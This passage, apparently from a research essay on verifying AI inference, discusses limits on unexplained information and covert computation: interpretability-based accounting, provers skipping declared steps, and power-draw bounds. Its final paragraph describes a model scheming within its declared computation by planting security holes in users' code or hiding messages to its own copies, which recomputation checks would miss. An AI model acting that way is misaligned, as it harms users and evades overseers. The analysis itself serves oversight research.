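An auditor could apply the same accounting to the unexplained part of a model by using only the explained part as the reference. Current explanations are far too incomplete for this to give a tight limit. The replacement model that Anthropic built from its largest cross-layer transcoder matched the original model's most likely next token on only half of the prompts. The reference gives any token other than its first choice a probability of at most 50%, so each such token has at least one unexplained bit. If the original always wrote its most likely token, the average would be at least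 half a bit per token on prompts like these, which is 25 times the figure for inexact recomputation with a known seed. This accounting would also measure only the unexplained information that reached the text, not the computation behind it.

Checking that outputs match doesn't limit computation in the data centre either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a prover could submit a program with steps that don't affect the output, skip those steps and use the time for something else. The prover could also declare a model whose answers a much smaller program can predict. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates how much secret computation would be consistent with a record of a computer's power use. A limit on computation would add to the limit on information, because a secret workload can run for months before it sends anything out.

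Both kinds of limit concern undeclared computation, but a model can scheme entirely within its declared computation. If it puts a security hole in a user's program, a recomputation with the same weights, inputs and seed reproduces the hole, and the verifier counts zero unexplained bits. The same is true if the model hides a message to another copy of itself in its answers. Rinberg and colleagues note this limitation for their own problem, where their scheme offers no defence against a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour.
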